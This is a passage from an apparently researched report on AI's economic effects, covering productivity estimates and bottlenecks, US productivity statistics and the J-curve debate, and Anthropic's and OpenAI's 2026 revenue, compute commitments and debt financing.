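| The Economist | 1.6-point rise in assisted hours, 15 to 30% gain | 0.25 to 0.5 points in one year |
| OECD | 30% saving per task | about 2.5 to 6% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's formula, other studies | about 7% over ten years |
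| Baily and colleagues | 60% of the economy, 30% gain | 18% over ten years |
| Merali | 19.9% of tasks, no deduction for unprofitable ones | about 20% over ten years |

### Bottlenecks

A worker spends 30 hours of a 100-hour project on tasks that AI can do twice as fast. Those tasks now take 15 hours and the other 70 hours stay the same, so the project takes 85 hours. The worker gets through projects about 18 per cent faster, because 100 ÷ 85 is 1.18. In general,

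overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the job that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster it makes that part.

| Share of job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +18% | +37% | +43% |
| 60% | +43% | +117% | +150% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +900% |

If AI helps with only 30 per cent of a job, it cannot make the worker 50 per cent faster, even if it does that part instantly. Doubling the speed of 60 per cent of the job saves as much time as doing 30 per cent of it instantly. For most jobs, a model that helps moderately with many tasks is therefore more useful than one that helps a great deal with a few.

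The same reasoning casts doubt on Merali's 20 per cent. If AI removed the entire labour cost of the exposed tasks, costs would fall by 0.199 × 0.57, or 11 per cent, and the same resources would produce about 13 per cent more. The gain can reach 20 per cent only if firms do far more of the newly cheap tasks and customers value the extra output. So far this has not happened in consumer software, where the number of new apps has risen sharply but their total use has not.

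The order of the tasks matters too. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that two occupations with the same average exposure may fare differently if the exposed tasks in one of them come one after another. For example, two ten-hour jobs might each have ten one-hour steps, five of which AI can do instantly. A person needs 20 minutes to check the work each time the AI hands it back. If the five steps are consecutive, the worker checks once and saves 4 hours 40 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, the worker checks five times and saves 3 hours 20 minutes.

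A similar problem arises between industries. If accounting gets cheaper and clients don't want much more of it, they may spend the savings on things like nursing care, where AI helps less. The OECD lowers its estimates to account for this shift. Arnon expects the opposite shift, since the industries most exposed to AI, such as software, have been growing faster than the rest.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

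A technology that brings a one-time cut in the cost of tasks raises the *level* of output. Productivity grows faster while firms adopt it and then returns to its old growth rate, though output stays higher than it would have been. A lasting rise in the *growth rate* is worth far more, but the two can look the same over ten years. The table shows an economy that starts with an output of 100.

| | After 10 years | After 30 years |
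|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 122 | 181 |
| The same, plus a one-off 5% gain spread over the first ten years | 128 | 190 |
| Growth of 2.5% a year for good | 128 | 210 |

Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent is a one-off gain, and so is nearly all of Arnon's. Arnon expects output in 2075 to be 3.7 per cent higher than it would be without AI. By then, Arnon expects AI to add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, all of it from the shift between industries.

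The same applies to estimates based on workers' time savings, since AI adds to growth only while the savings are rising. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of hours saved rose by 0.59 percentage points in the year to the last quarter of 2025, and by 0.36 percentage points in the year to spring 2026. AI may therefore be adding less to growth than before, even though it saves a larger share of hours.

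Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek argue that AI will also raise growth permanently, by a percentage point a year, because it will help researchers and engineers innovate faster. Without AI, output after twenty years would be about a third above today's level. Their 18 per cent gain alone would raise that to nearly 60 per cent, and adding the extra growth would bring output to nearly double today's level. Most of the difference between a modest forecast and a very large one can therefore come from a single assumption about research.

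Faster research does not guarantee permanently faster growth. In many economic models, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-time speed-up of research raises growth only temporarily, though output stays higher than it would have been. Bottlenecks also limit the gains. If AI halves a two-year design stage in a ten-year drug project but the clinical trials take as long as before, the drug arrives only a year sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites Jones for the bottleneck argument, but it also cites a 2026 model in which growth accelerates without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough.

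### What the low estimates leave out

The main objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that AI may do more than make existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, begins with the four channels in his model. His calculation covers only two of them, AI taking over tasks from people and AI helping people with tasks they keep. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and entirely new tasks. A free tutor for a pupil whose parents could never have paid for one cuts nobody's costs, so it has no value in the formula. Arnon notes that his own estimate similarly leaves out changes in quality, new products and the effect on innovation. He adds that quality could fall as well as rise.

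Acemoglu accepts that these things could happen. He wrote in 2024 that there was "a huge degree of uncertainty", that models might soon affect far more than 4.6 per cent of tasks, and that AI might transform science. He thought this unlikely, mainly because very few American companies were using AI and productive use would spread slowly. He has also argued that some new uses of AI have negative social value. Hype could also reduce the gains if firms rush to automate work that people do better.

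His argument about slow adoption is strongest for ordinary office work, and later evidence partly supports it, as most firms that use AI have changed little. The argument is much weaker for research, because a laboratory that finds a better battery with AI's help can benefit millions of people who never use a language model. The research gains might still be small or slow to reach customers, but low AI use in ordinary firms is not evidence of that.

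### Inputs that 2026 evidence has changed

Of the inputs to these calculations, the share of affected tasks has changed most. Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. FRED Blog reports that by spring 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, Americans were using generative AI in 6.3 per cent of their working hours. The share fell to 5.3 per cent in August, still above Acemoglu's figure. The comparison is imperfect, because people may use AI for an hour without saving anything. About a quarter of American firms now use AI, so Acemoglu's remark that very few companies do is also out of date. The share of tasks exposed to AI is probably higher than he or Arnon assumed, because the exposure ratings describe models that could not work as agents.

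Evidence on the size of the saving is less clear. Programmers write far more code with agents, which suggests a saving well above 27 per cent on that step. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of tasks that the average firm completed after adopting agents. Their result is more relevant because the formula concerns the cost of finished work.

Running the models has also become a significant cost for heavy users. Merali's 20 per cent figure depends on this cost staying low, but at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month. For a developer who costs $10,000 a month, a labour saving of 27 per cent would be worth $2,700, or about $1,850 after subtracting that spending.

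Workers said they saved about 2.2 per cent of all hours in spring 2026, which would raise productivity by about 1.7 per cent if it converted at the same rate as in the St. Louis Fed's calculations. The gain would stay below Acemoglu's ceiling only if more than 60 per cent of that saving were imagined by workers or wasted by employers. This is possible, since more than 60 per cent of the saving that METR's programmers reported was imaginary.

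## National productivity statistics

If AI raises productivity as much as workers' reported time savings imply, some of the gain should be visible in national statistics. American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

### How statisticians measure output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the main American figures every quarter in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It calculates productivity by dividing an index of nonfarm businesses' inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked, including those of owners and unpaid family members. Productivity growth is therefore roughly output growth minus growth in hours. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent and hours did not change, so productivity also grew at 4.9 per cent, the fastest rate since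 2020.

US output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, or about 0.9 per cent in three months. Nearly all of the revision came from output, because fuller data had raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so it multiplies an error in one quarter by about four. Growth over the whole year changed much less, from 2.1 per cent in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 per cent in the December release.

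Growth also swings widely from quarter to quarter. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a table that uses a slightly different measure, puts the annual rate of labour productivity growth at 4.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, 2.3 in the fourth, 0.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.2 in the second. Someone following the latest figures could have concluded in December that a boom had arrived and in the spring that it was over.

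Recessions distort the figures too. Suppose that half of a country's working hours go into software, at $170 of output an hour, and half into restaurants, at $30. The average is $100. If a pandemic halves the hours in restaurants, the average rises to about $123, though nobody has become more productive. It falls back when restaurant hours recover. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks that changes in the mix of work and in how intensively firms used their staff and equipment probably explain most of the sharp rise and fall in American productivity during the pandemic.

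To limit these distortions, economists compare whole business cycles. American productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous cycle (2007 to 2019). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so recent growth is ordinary by post-war standards and looks fast mainly because growth in the 2010s was slow. Syverson calculates that a decade of growth at 2.2 per cent a year instead of 1.5 would still leave GDP per person 7 per cent higher.

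Productivity growth also varies by sector. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 5.0 per cent at corporations outside finance and fell 0.1 per cent in manufacturing.

### The case that AI is already visible

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the government cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Because output was still growing, Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the revision implied a jump in productivity. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade.

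Part of Brynjolfsson's evidence was forecasters' estimate that GDP was growing at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, now puts growth in that quarter at 0.2 per cent. The lower figure weakens Brynjolfsson's argument less than the size of the change suggests, because GDP includes the government and the productivity figures do not. Business productivity still grew at 2.3 per cent that quarter by the San Francisco Fed's measure. Brynjolfsson cautioned that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend. Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent over the latest year suggests that the improvement has lasted but has not sped up.

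Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026 after further revisions, according to aleximas, who had come to the same view. Furman calculated that productivity had grown by 2.8 per cent over one year, 2.5 per cent a year over two, and 2.2 per cent a year over six. The level of productivity was 2.2 per cent higher than the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, had expected in January 2020. That is a gain from all causes of less than 0.4 percentage points a year over six years. Furman also cited the growing number of studies finding gains inside firms, and concluded only that AI may be contributing.

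Data for one industry support him. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The gap is usually smaller. Since 2010, output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7 per cent a year in the sector and 1.2 per cent in the economy. However, the sector employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers, and it includes data centres, which sell computing power to AI companies, so some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

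Surveys show yearly rises in the time workers report saving with AI. Converted into output by the St. Louis Fed's method, the latest rises would add about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is between a third and a little over half of the 0.8-point improvement on the previous business cycle. But AI can't have contributed much in 2023, when few people used it at work, and workers may be exaggerating their savings. AI therefore seems more likely to be one cause of the faster growth than the main one.

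### Timing, industries and the business cycle

Productivity growth sped up too early for AI to have started the increase, as Carollo and colleagues found. Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. He notes that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI could still be helping to sustain the faster growth, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer it lasts.

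The gains also come from less than half of the economy. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) ranked industries by how much they contributed to productivity growth between mid-2022 and mid-2025. The lowest-ranked industries, which make up about 64 per cent of the economy, together contributed nothing, because the gains of some offset the losses of others. The rest produced the whole net gain of 2.5 per cent a year. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate, which had also led in the 2010s.

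Çakır Melek and Miller compared these results with the Census Bureau's figures for AI use. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. But AI use explained only 19 per cent of the differences in growth between industries. It explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, though manufacturers use AI less.

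Syverson also found that industries with more AI use had larger improvements, but retail caused a similar problem. The link was weak enough to be due to chance, mainly because retail productivity sped up a great deal although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the link was more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against trusting a result that depends on dropping an inconvenient industry.

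The share of firms using AI may be a poor measure for this purpose because it ignores how much they use it. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, instead uses workers' reports of frequent use and compares the same industry across states. Output after 2020 was stronger where more workers used AI often. The pattern disappeared when they used the Census Bureau's measure of firms. But the workers reported their use in 2025 and 2026, and the output figures end in 2024, so growing businesses may have adopted AI more readily. Makridis and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

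*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a different cause. Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly, and later let their workforces shrink. If a warehouse with 100 staff needs only 95 and stops replacing people who leave, its output per worker eventually rises by about 5 per cent without any new technology. Luck found that growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most extra workers. Six measures of exposure to AI, one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted neither which industries cut back on hours nor which became more productive.

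Luck also compares the present with the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while hours have grown much more slowly, as in the recovery after the 2009 recession. Over the latest year, output rose by 2.6 per cent and hours by only 0.2 per cent, which fits this pattern.

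This is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole improvement, but it has two weaknesses. Luck's industry data stop in 2024, before agents improved. Firms can also release their spare workers only once, and the end of 2021 was almost five years ago. If releasing them were still the main cause, one might expect unemployment to have risen. Li (2026) reports in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that it has stayed near 4.1 per cent since late 2024, and infers that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. If businesses kept output growing at its old pace with fewer people to hire, they did become more productive, whether through AI or something else.

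European figures also suggest that AI is not the main cause of recent American productivity growth. The business news site Quartz reports that American labour productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year recently, faster than in advanced European economies. Yet the survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that British and German firms were not far behind American ones in using AI. American firms may use AI more heavily, but European firms can buy the same models, so most of the American lead probably comes from something else.

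### Data centres, imported chips and total factor productivity

AI can also raise measured output before it helps any users, because building a data centre counts as production. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Virginia, with $4 billion going to American builders, engineers and software firms and $6 billion to foreign makers of servers and chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports and GDP rises by $4 billion.

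The effect on output per hour depends on how many hours of work the $4 billion takes. If the average American hour produces $100 of output and the project takes 20 million hours, each of those hours produces $200 and raises the national average. If it takes 40 million hours, the average does not change. Neither result depends on how useful the data centre later turns out to be.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated the net effect of AI investment on US GDP growth by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers and adjusting for trade. The contribution was meaningful from early 2025 to early 2026 but varied a lot between quarters. When imports of computers and parts rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The estimate also includes ordinary office computers and software, because the national accounts have no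 separate line for AI.

Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, drew a similar distinction in November 2026. He said the construction boom was already raising demand and inflation, while any productivity gains that might lower prices lay in the future (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

Total factor productivity is more useful than output per hour for judging AI's effect on its users, because it leaves out the growth that comes from giving each worker more equipment. It has also improved much less. Li reports that output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022. Additional capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 percentage points of that growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor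 productivity grew by 0.7 per cent a year, up from 0.5 per cent in the earlier period. It grew by 2 per cent a year during the boom of 1996 to 2004.

Slow hiring may also explain some of capital's contribution to productivity growth. If one person leaves an office with ten staff and ten computers, the other nine have 11 per cent more equipment each, though the office has bought nothing. Luck finds that capital has grown more slowly since 2022 than before the pandemic, but that growth in hours worked has slowed more.

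The San Francisco Fed also adjusts total factor productivity for how hard firms use their workers and machines. The adjusted measure fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to mid-2026. It is hard to believe that American businesses really became less efficient, so the fall is better evidence that the estimate is rough. But one would not expect a fall if AI had already made the whole economy much more efficient.

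In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Andrew Foerster and Hamza Abdelrahman use a statistical model to compare recent US data with past booms and slow periods. The model estimated the probability that the United States was in a period of fast productivity growth at the end of 2025 as 57 per cent based on labour productivity and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. When given only the data up to 1997, the model was also inconclusive about the 1990s boom, which had already begun.

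Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalls that the productivity figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that later revisions placed its start before 1995. Flat statistics therefore cannot rule out a boom while it is happening. Strong statistics are uncertain too, so forecasters should be slow to treat 2.4 per cent growth as permanent. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office began allowing for productivity gains from AI in February 2026, and the government could have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the recent improvement proves temporary.

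### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson explain weak statistics during a technological change with what they call the *productivity J-curve*. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to train people, redesign jobs and reorganise. This work is an investment, like a new building, because it helps firms produce more later. But accountants usually record it as an ordinary cost, so the statistics include the hours people spend on it and leave out what they create. Measured productivity therefore first falls below its true level and later rises quickly.

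Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and redesign the business around AI, and their work is worth what it costs. They then return to their old jobs, and the new system raises everyone's output by 8 per cent.

| | Goods produced | Value of the redesign work | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with the redesign |
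|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 1 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 2 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 | $10.8m | none | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent in the first year and jumps by almost 14 per cent in the third, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 8 per cent. The statistics also overstate total factor productivity in the third year. Part of the extra $0.8 million of output is a normal return on the system, which cost $1 million to build, but because the statistics omit the system, they count the whole $0.8 million as a gain in efficiency.

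Measured growth is too low only in year 1, when hidden investment increases. In year 2 hidden investment stays the same, so measured growth is correct, although the measured level is still too low. The J-curve can therefore explain years of slow growth only if firms keep increasing their hidden investment.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated, according to aleximas, that counting the hidden investments that went with computers and software would raise the level of total factor productivity by 15.9 per cent. Syverson says that with earlier technologies, productivity may have been underestimated for well over a decade.

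This makes the theory hard to refute. Syverson accepts that even persistently slow growth while AI was in wide use would not show that AI had no effect. Weak figures would fit the early part of the curve, and strong figures would fit the later part. Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" is also hard to test, because a rise in productivity from any other cause would look the same.

Evidence from individual firms could test the J-curve theory better than national totals can. The theory predicts that firms that spend heavily on training and reorganisation will do worse at first and better later than similar firms that do not. Research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues suggests that this happens with AI, according to aleximas. If heavy investors still had no gains after five or ten years, the J-curve would be a poor explanation for AI, even though gains from other technologies may have taken longer.

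The theory also requires firms to make the investment, but most firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey had made no changes to their business. A firm that pays for chatbot subscriptions and changes nothing else has no investment missing from the statistics. The J-curve may well describe the minority of firms that are reorganising around agents, but it only weakly explains the small gains at the rest.

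### Observations that would separate the two readings

A few measurements would make it much clearer whether AI is driving the improvement in productivity or older and temporary causes are.

| What to watch | If AI is the main cause | If other causes are | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in productivity growth between heavy and light users of AI | widens | stays about the same | steady for broad groups; information pulling ahead |
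| Industries contributing to growth | more of them | few | industries making up 64% of the economy added nothing on balance to mid-2025 |
| Productivity growth when hiring recovers | continues | falls back | hiring is still slow |
| Total factor productivity | speeds up | stays slow | 0.7% a year since 2023 |

Soto and colleagues consider a widening gap in productivity growth between industries an important sign of AI's effect. They sorted industries by exposure to AI and found that productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which contains information, finance, and professional and business services. But the difference has been fairly consistent over time, so it may have nothing to do with AI. The gap would be evidence of an effect only if it grew larger than it has been in the past, and it should appear in industries that buy AI, such as insurance and law, as well as among the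 companies that sell it. The test would be more precise if statistical agencies measured how much firms use AI instead of whether they use it.

Even a real productivity gap between heavy users of AI and others could be hard to see in services. Statisticians often estimate an industry's output from its revenue, adjusted for prices. If AI lets translators do twice as much work for the same total revenue, their output has doubled, but the figures will show no change unless the price index reflects the halved price per page. Weak measured growth among heavy users would therefore be less conclusive than strong growth.

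Luck attributes the growth in productivity to spare workers left over from the pandemic, and he expects that growth to slow as employers return to normal hiring and hours catch up. If hours grew by 1 per cent a year or more and productivity kept growing above 2 per cent, spare workers could no longer be the reason.

The timing of model improvements provides another test. Coding agents became much more useful at the end of 2025, and software firms and other heavy users adopted them within months. If AI is an important cause, productivity growth in those industries should have sped up again during 2026, and by more than in construction or restaurants. Detailed industry figures for 2026 would show whether it did.

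## Spending, revenue and investment

Detailed industry statistics for 2026 will take time to appear, but AI companies' sales figures come out every quarter. Revenue is evidence of usefulness because a firm that pays for a model presumably expects to gain more than the price. It is somewhat better evidence than a survey answer because the buyer has spent money. But firms also pay for trials they later abandon, managers buy what their competitors are buying, and a well-funded seller can win customers by charging less than the service costs to run.

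### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table uses the summary of the accounts in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Some of the figures were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods. "Compute" means computing power.

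| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | −$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | −$0.6bn |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion spent matching employees' donations to charity. Compute rented at short notice costs much more than compute under long contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes Anthropic had issued that lenders can convert into shares. The accounts record a loss when those notes become more valuable.

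Subsidised prices probably don't explain most of these sales. Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times its spending on compute, which includes research and training as well as serving customers. Some subscriptions may still lose money. OpenAI depends more on its investors. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion.

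Abandoned trials are an even less likely explanation. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier. Customers who had only been curious would have left or kept their spending small. About 79 per cent of revenue also came from usage charges rather than subscriptions, so a customer who stops using the models mostly stops paying.

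Fashion and waste are harder to rule out as reasons for the spending. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output also increased its spending on Claude Code twentyfold in nine months, but its output grew far less. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand, but unattended agents can clearly run up unintended bills. Axios found companies pushing back against such costs in June, and some were considering cheaper models. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47 per cent in the following quarter, down from 144 per cent the quarter before.

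### OpenAI's annualised revenue

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reports that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections.

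A company's annualised revenue can be far from what it has earned. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion for the end of October, but its revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. Both figures are accurate, and they differ because Anthropic is growing fast. The $80 billion will become a year's revenue only if customers keep spending at the same rate.

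AI companies also count sales through partners differently. If a customer buys $100 of model use through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one company may record $100 of revenue and another $80. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, which counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the later cut to $50 billion partly to this accounting difference. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's $80 billion therefore exaggerates the gap between them.

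### Who the customers are

About 11,900 businesses, each spending at least $100,000, provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. They spent an average of $2.2 million, and roughly 250 of them spent more than $10 million. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10 per cent.

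OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, but Blake reports that business customers provided more than half of its revenue for the first time in the third quarter, and that coding agents were one of the main reasons. Programmers also generate most of the text in the usage records. Together, these findings suggest that a large part of the industry's income comes from software work. The revenue is strong evidence that language models are useful to programmers, but weaker evidence that they are useful in every office.

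Some large buyers are software companies that build Claude into their own products, so their spending lasts only as long as their customers keep buying. They can also switch suppliers quickly. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began offering a competing legal product. Such a switch hurts Anthropic's shareholders, but it isn't evidence that lawyers find language models less useful.

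### How much revenue would repay the spending

*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Scherer puts the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 at $650 billion, while the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about $130 billion. The comparison is rough. Soto and colleagues point out that the companies' capital expenditure includes things unrelated to AI and leaves out leased data centres. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services. Most importantly, the companies will use the equipment for several years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to repay one year's spending.

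A simple calculation gives a better benchmark. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a return of r a year, the equipment must bring in a yearly surplus of

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

after running costs. With an outlay of $100 billion, a life of five years and a return of 10 per cent, that is $26.4 billion a year. If electricity, staff and other costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the company needs sales of $44 billion a year. The table varies the assumptions, all of which are illustrative.

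| $100 billion spent on | Surplus needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that last five years | $26.4bn | $44bn |
| Chips that last three years | $40.2bn | $67bn |
| Chips that last five years but stand idle in the first | $34.7bn | $58bn |
| $60bn of chips (five years) and $40bn of buildings and power supply (20 years) | $20.5bn | $34bn |

Scaled up to $650 billion, the first and last rows imply that the companies need revenue of roughly $290 billion and $220 billion a year for the 2026 spending alone. If they spent the same amount every year, all on five-year chips, they would eventually have five years' purchases in use and need about $1.4 trillion a year. That revenue has to come from final customers and can be counted only once. When Anthropic pays Google for computing, Google records revenue, but the money must ultimately come from Anthropic's customers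 or investors.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay profitable. A chip may work for eight years but lose most of its value after three, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The result also depends on how quickly models become more efficient. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If so, customers must ask for three times as much work every year to keep the same chips busy. So far they have asked for far more, largely because an agent's task uses many times as much computing as a chatbot's answer. Whether demand keeps growing faster than efficiency is probably the most important uncertainty in the investment case.

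Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total. According to Sacra, about $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $378 billion between then and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. Compute costs were 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year in the later period, two and a half times its annualised figure for October.

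Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so it might well meet its spending obligations, which run to 2045. But its contracts with customers guarantee only $13.8 billion of future revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these would cover roughly the first two years of its obligations. After that, the company would depend on growth or new investors.

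### Debt and circular financing

AI companies and their suppliers are increasingly borrowing to fund their spending, so disappointing returns from AI could hurt lenders as well as shareholders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years, with outside finance covering about half.

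The Bank of England's warning was stronger a year later. It expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The Bank found that cloud companies, chip makers and data-centre operators together are borrowing more than the governments of some large rich countries, including Britain.

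Some of this borrowing does not appear on technology companies' balance sheets, which therefore understate what the companies owe. A technology company may set up a separate firm that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to the technology company. The separate firm records the loan, but the technology company has promised to pay the rent and perhaps to cover losses.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also calls the financing "circular". If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the provider's computers, the provider reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and is also the supplier of at least $121 billion of its future computing. Such deals can be sensible, since the supplier shares the risk and the laboratory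 gets capacity it could not otherwise afford. But they mean that one company's trouble spreads quickly to its partners. They also make sales of chips and cloud services poor evidence of usefulness, and what users pay the laboratories is much better evidence.

The Bank said that AI investment had supported the world economy, and that sharp falls in AI shares had so far done little damage to other markets. It did not predict a crash, but it is concerned that lenders could lose money at the same time if expectations of AI revenue fell. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, named late profits as one danger, along with overvalued returns and a loss of public trust. Late profits matter because, as the idle-chips row of the table shows, if chips sit idle for one year out of five, the revenue needed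 rises by almost a third, even if every customer eventually arrives.

### The case for the spending

Defenders of the investment can point to shortages. Companies were paying a premium for short-term compute in 2026, and Carollo and colleagues, who attribute the building boom to present as well as expected demand, found that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre supplies had risen. Neither would happen if data centres were standing empty. Long contracts are also cheaper, so a company that expects to need the capacity saves money by committing early. Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term compute with such contracts.

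The accounts of Anthropic, the leading laboratory, also look better than critics predicted. Excluding share-based pay and donations, its operating profit was 15 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 per cent in the previous quarter. That fits poorly with Marcus's argument that price competition keeps profits out of reach. But the pressure Marcus describes is real, as Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

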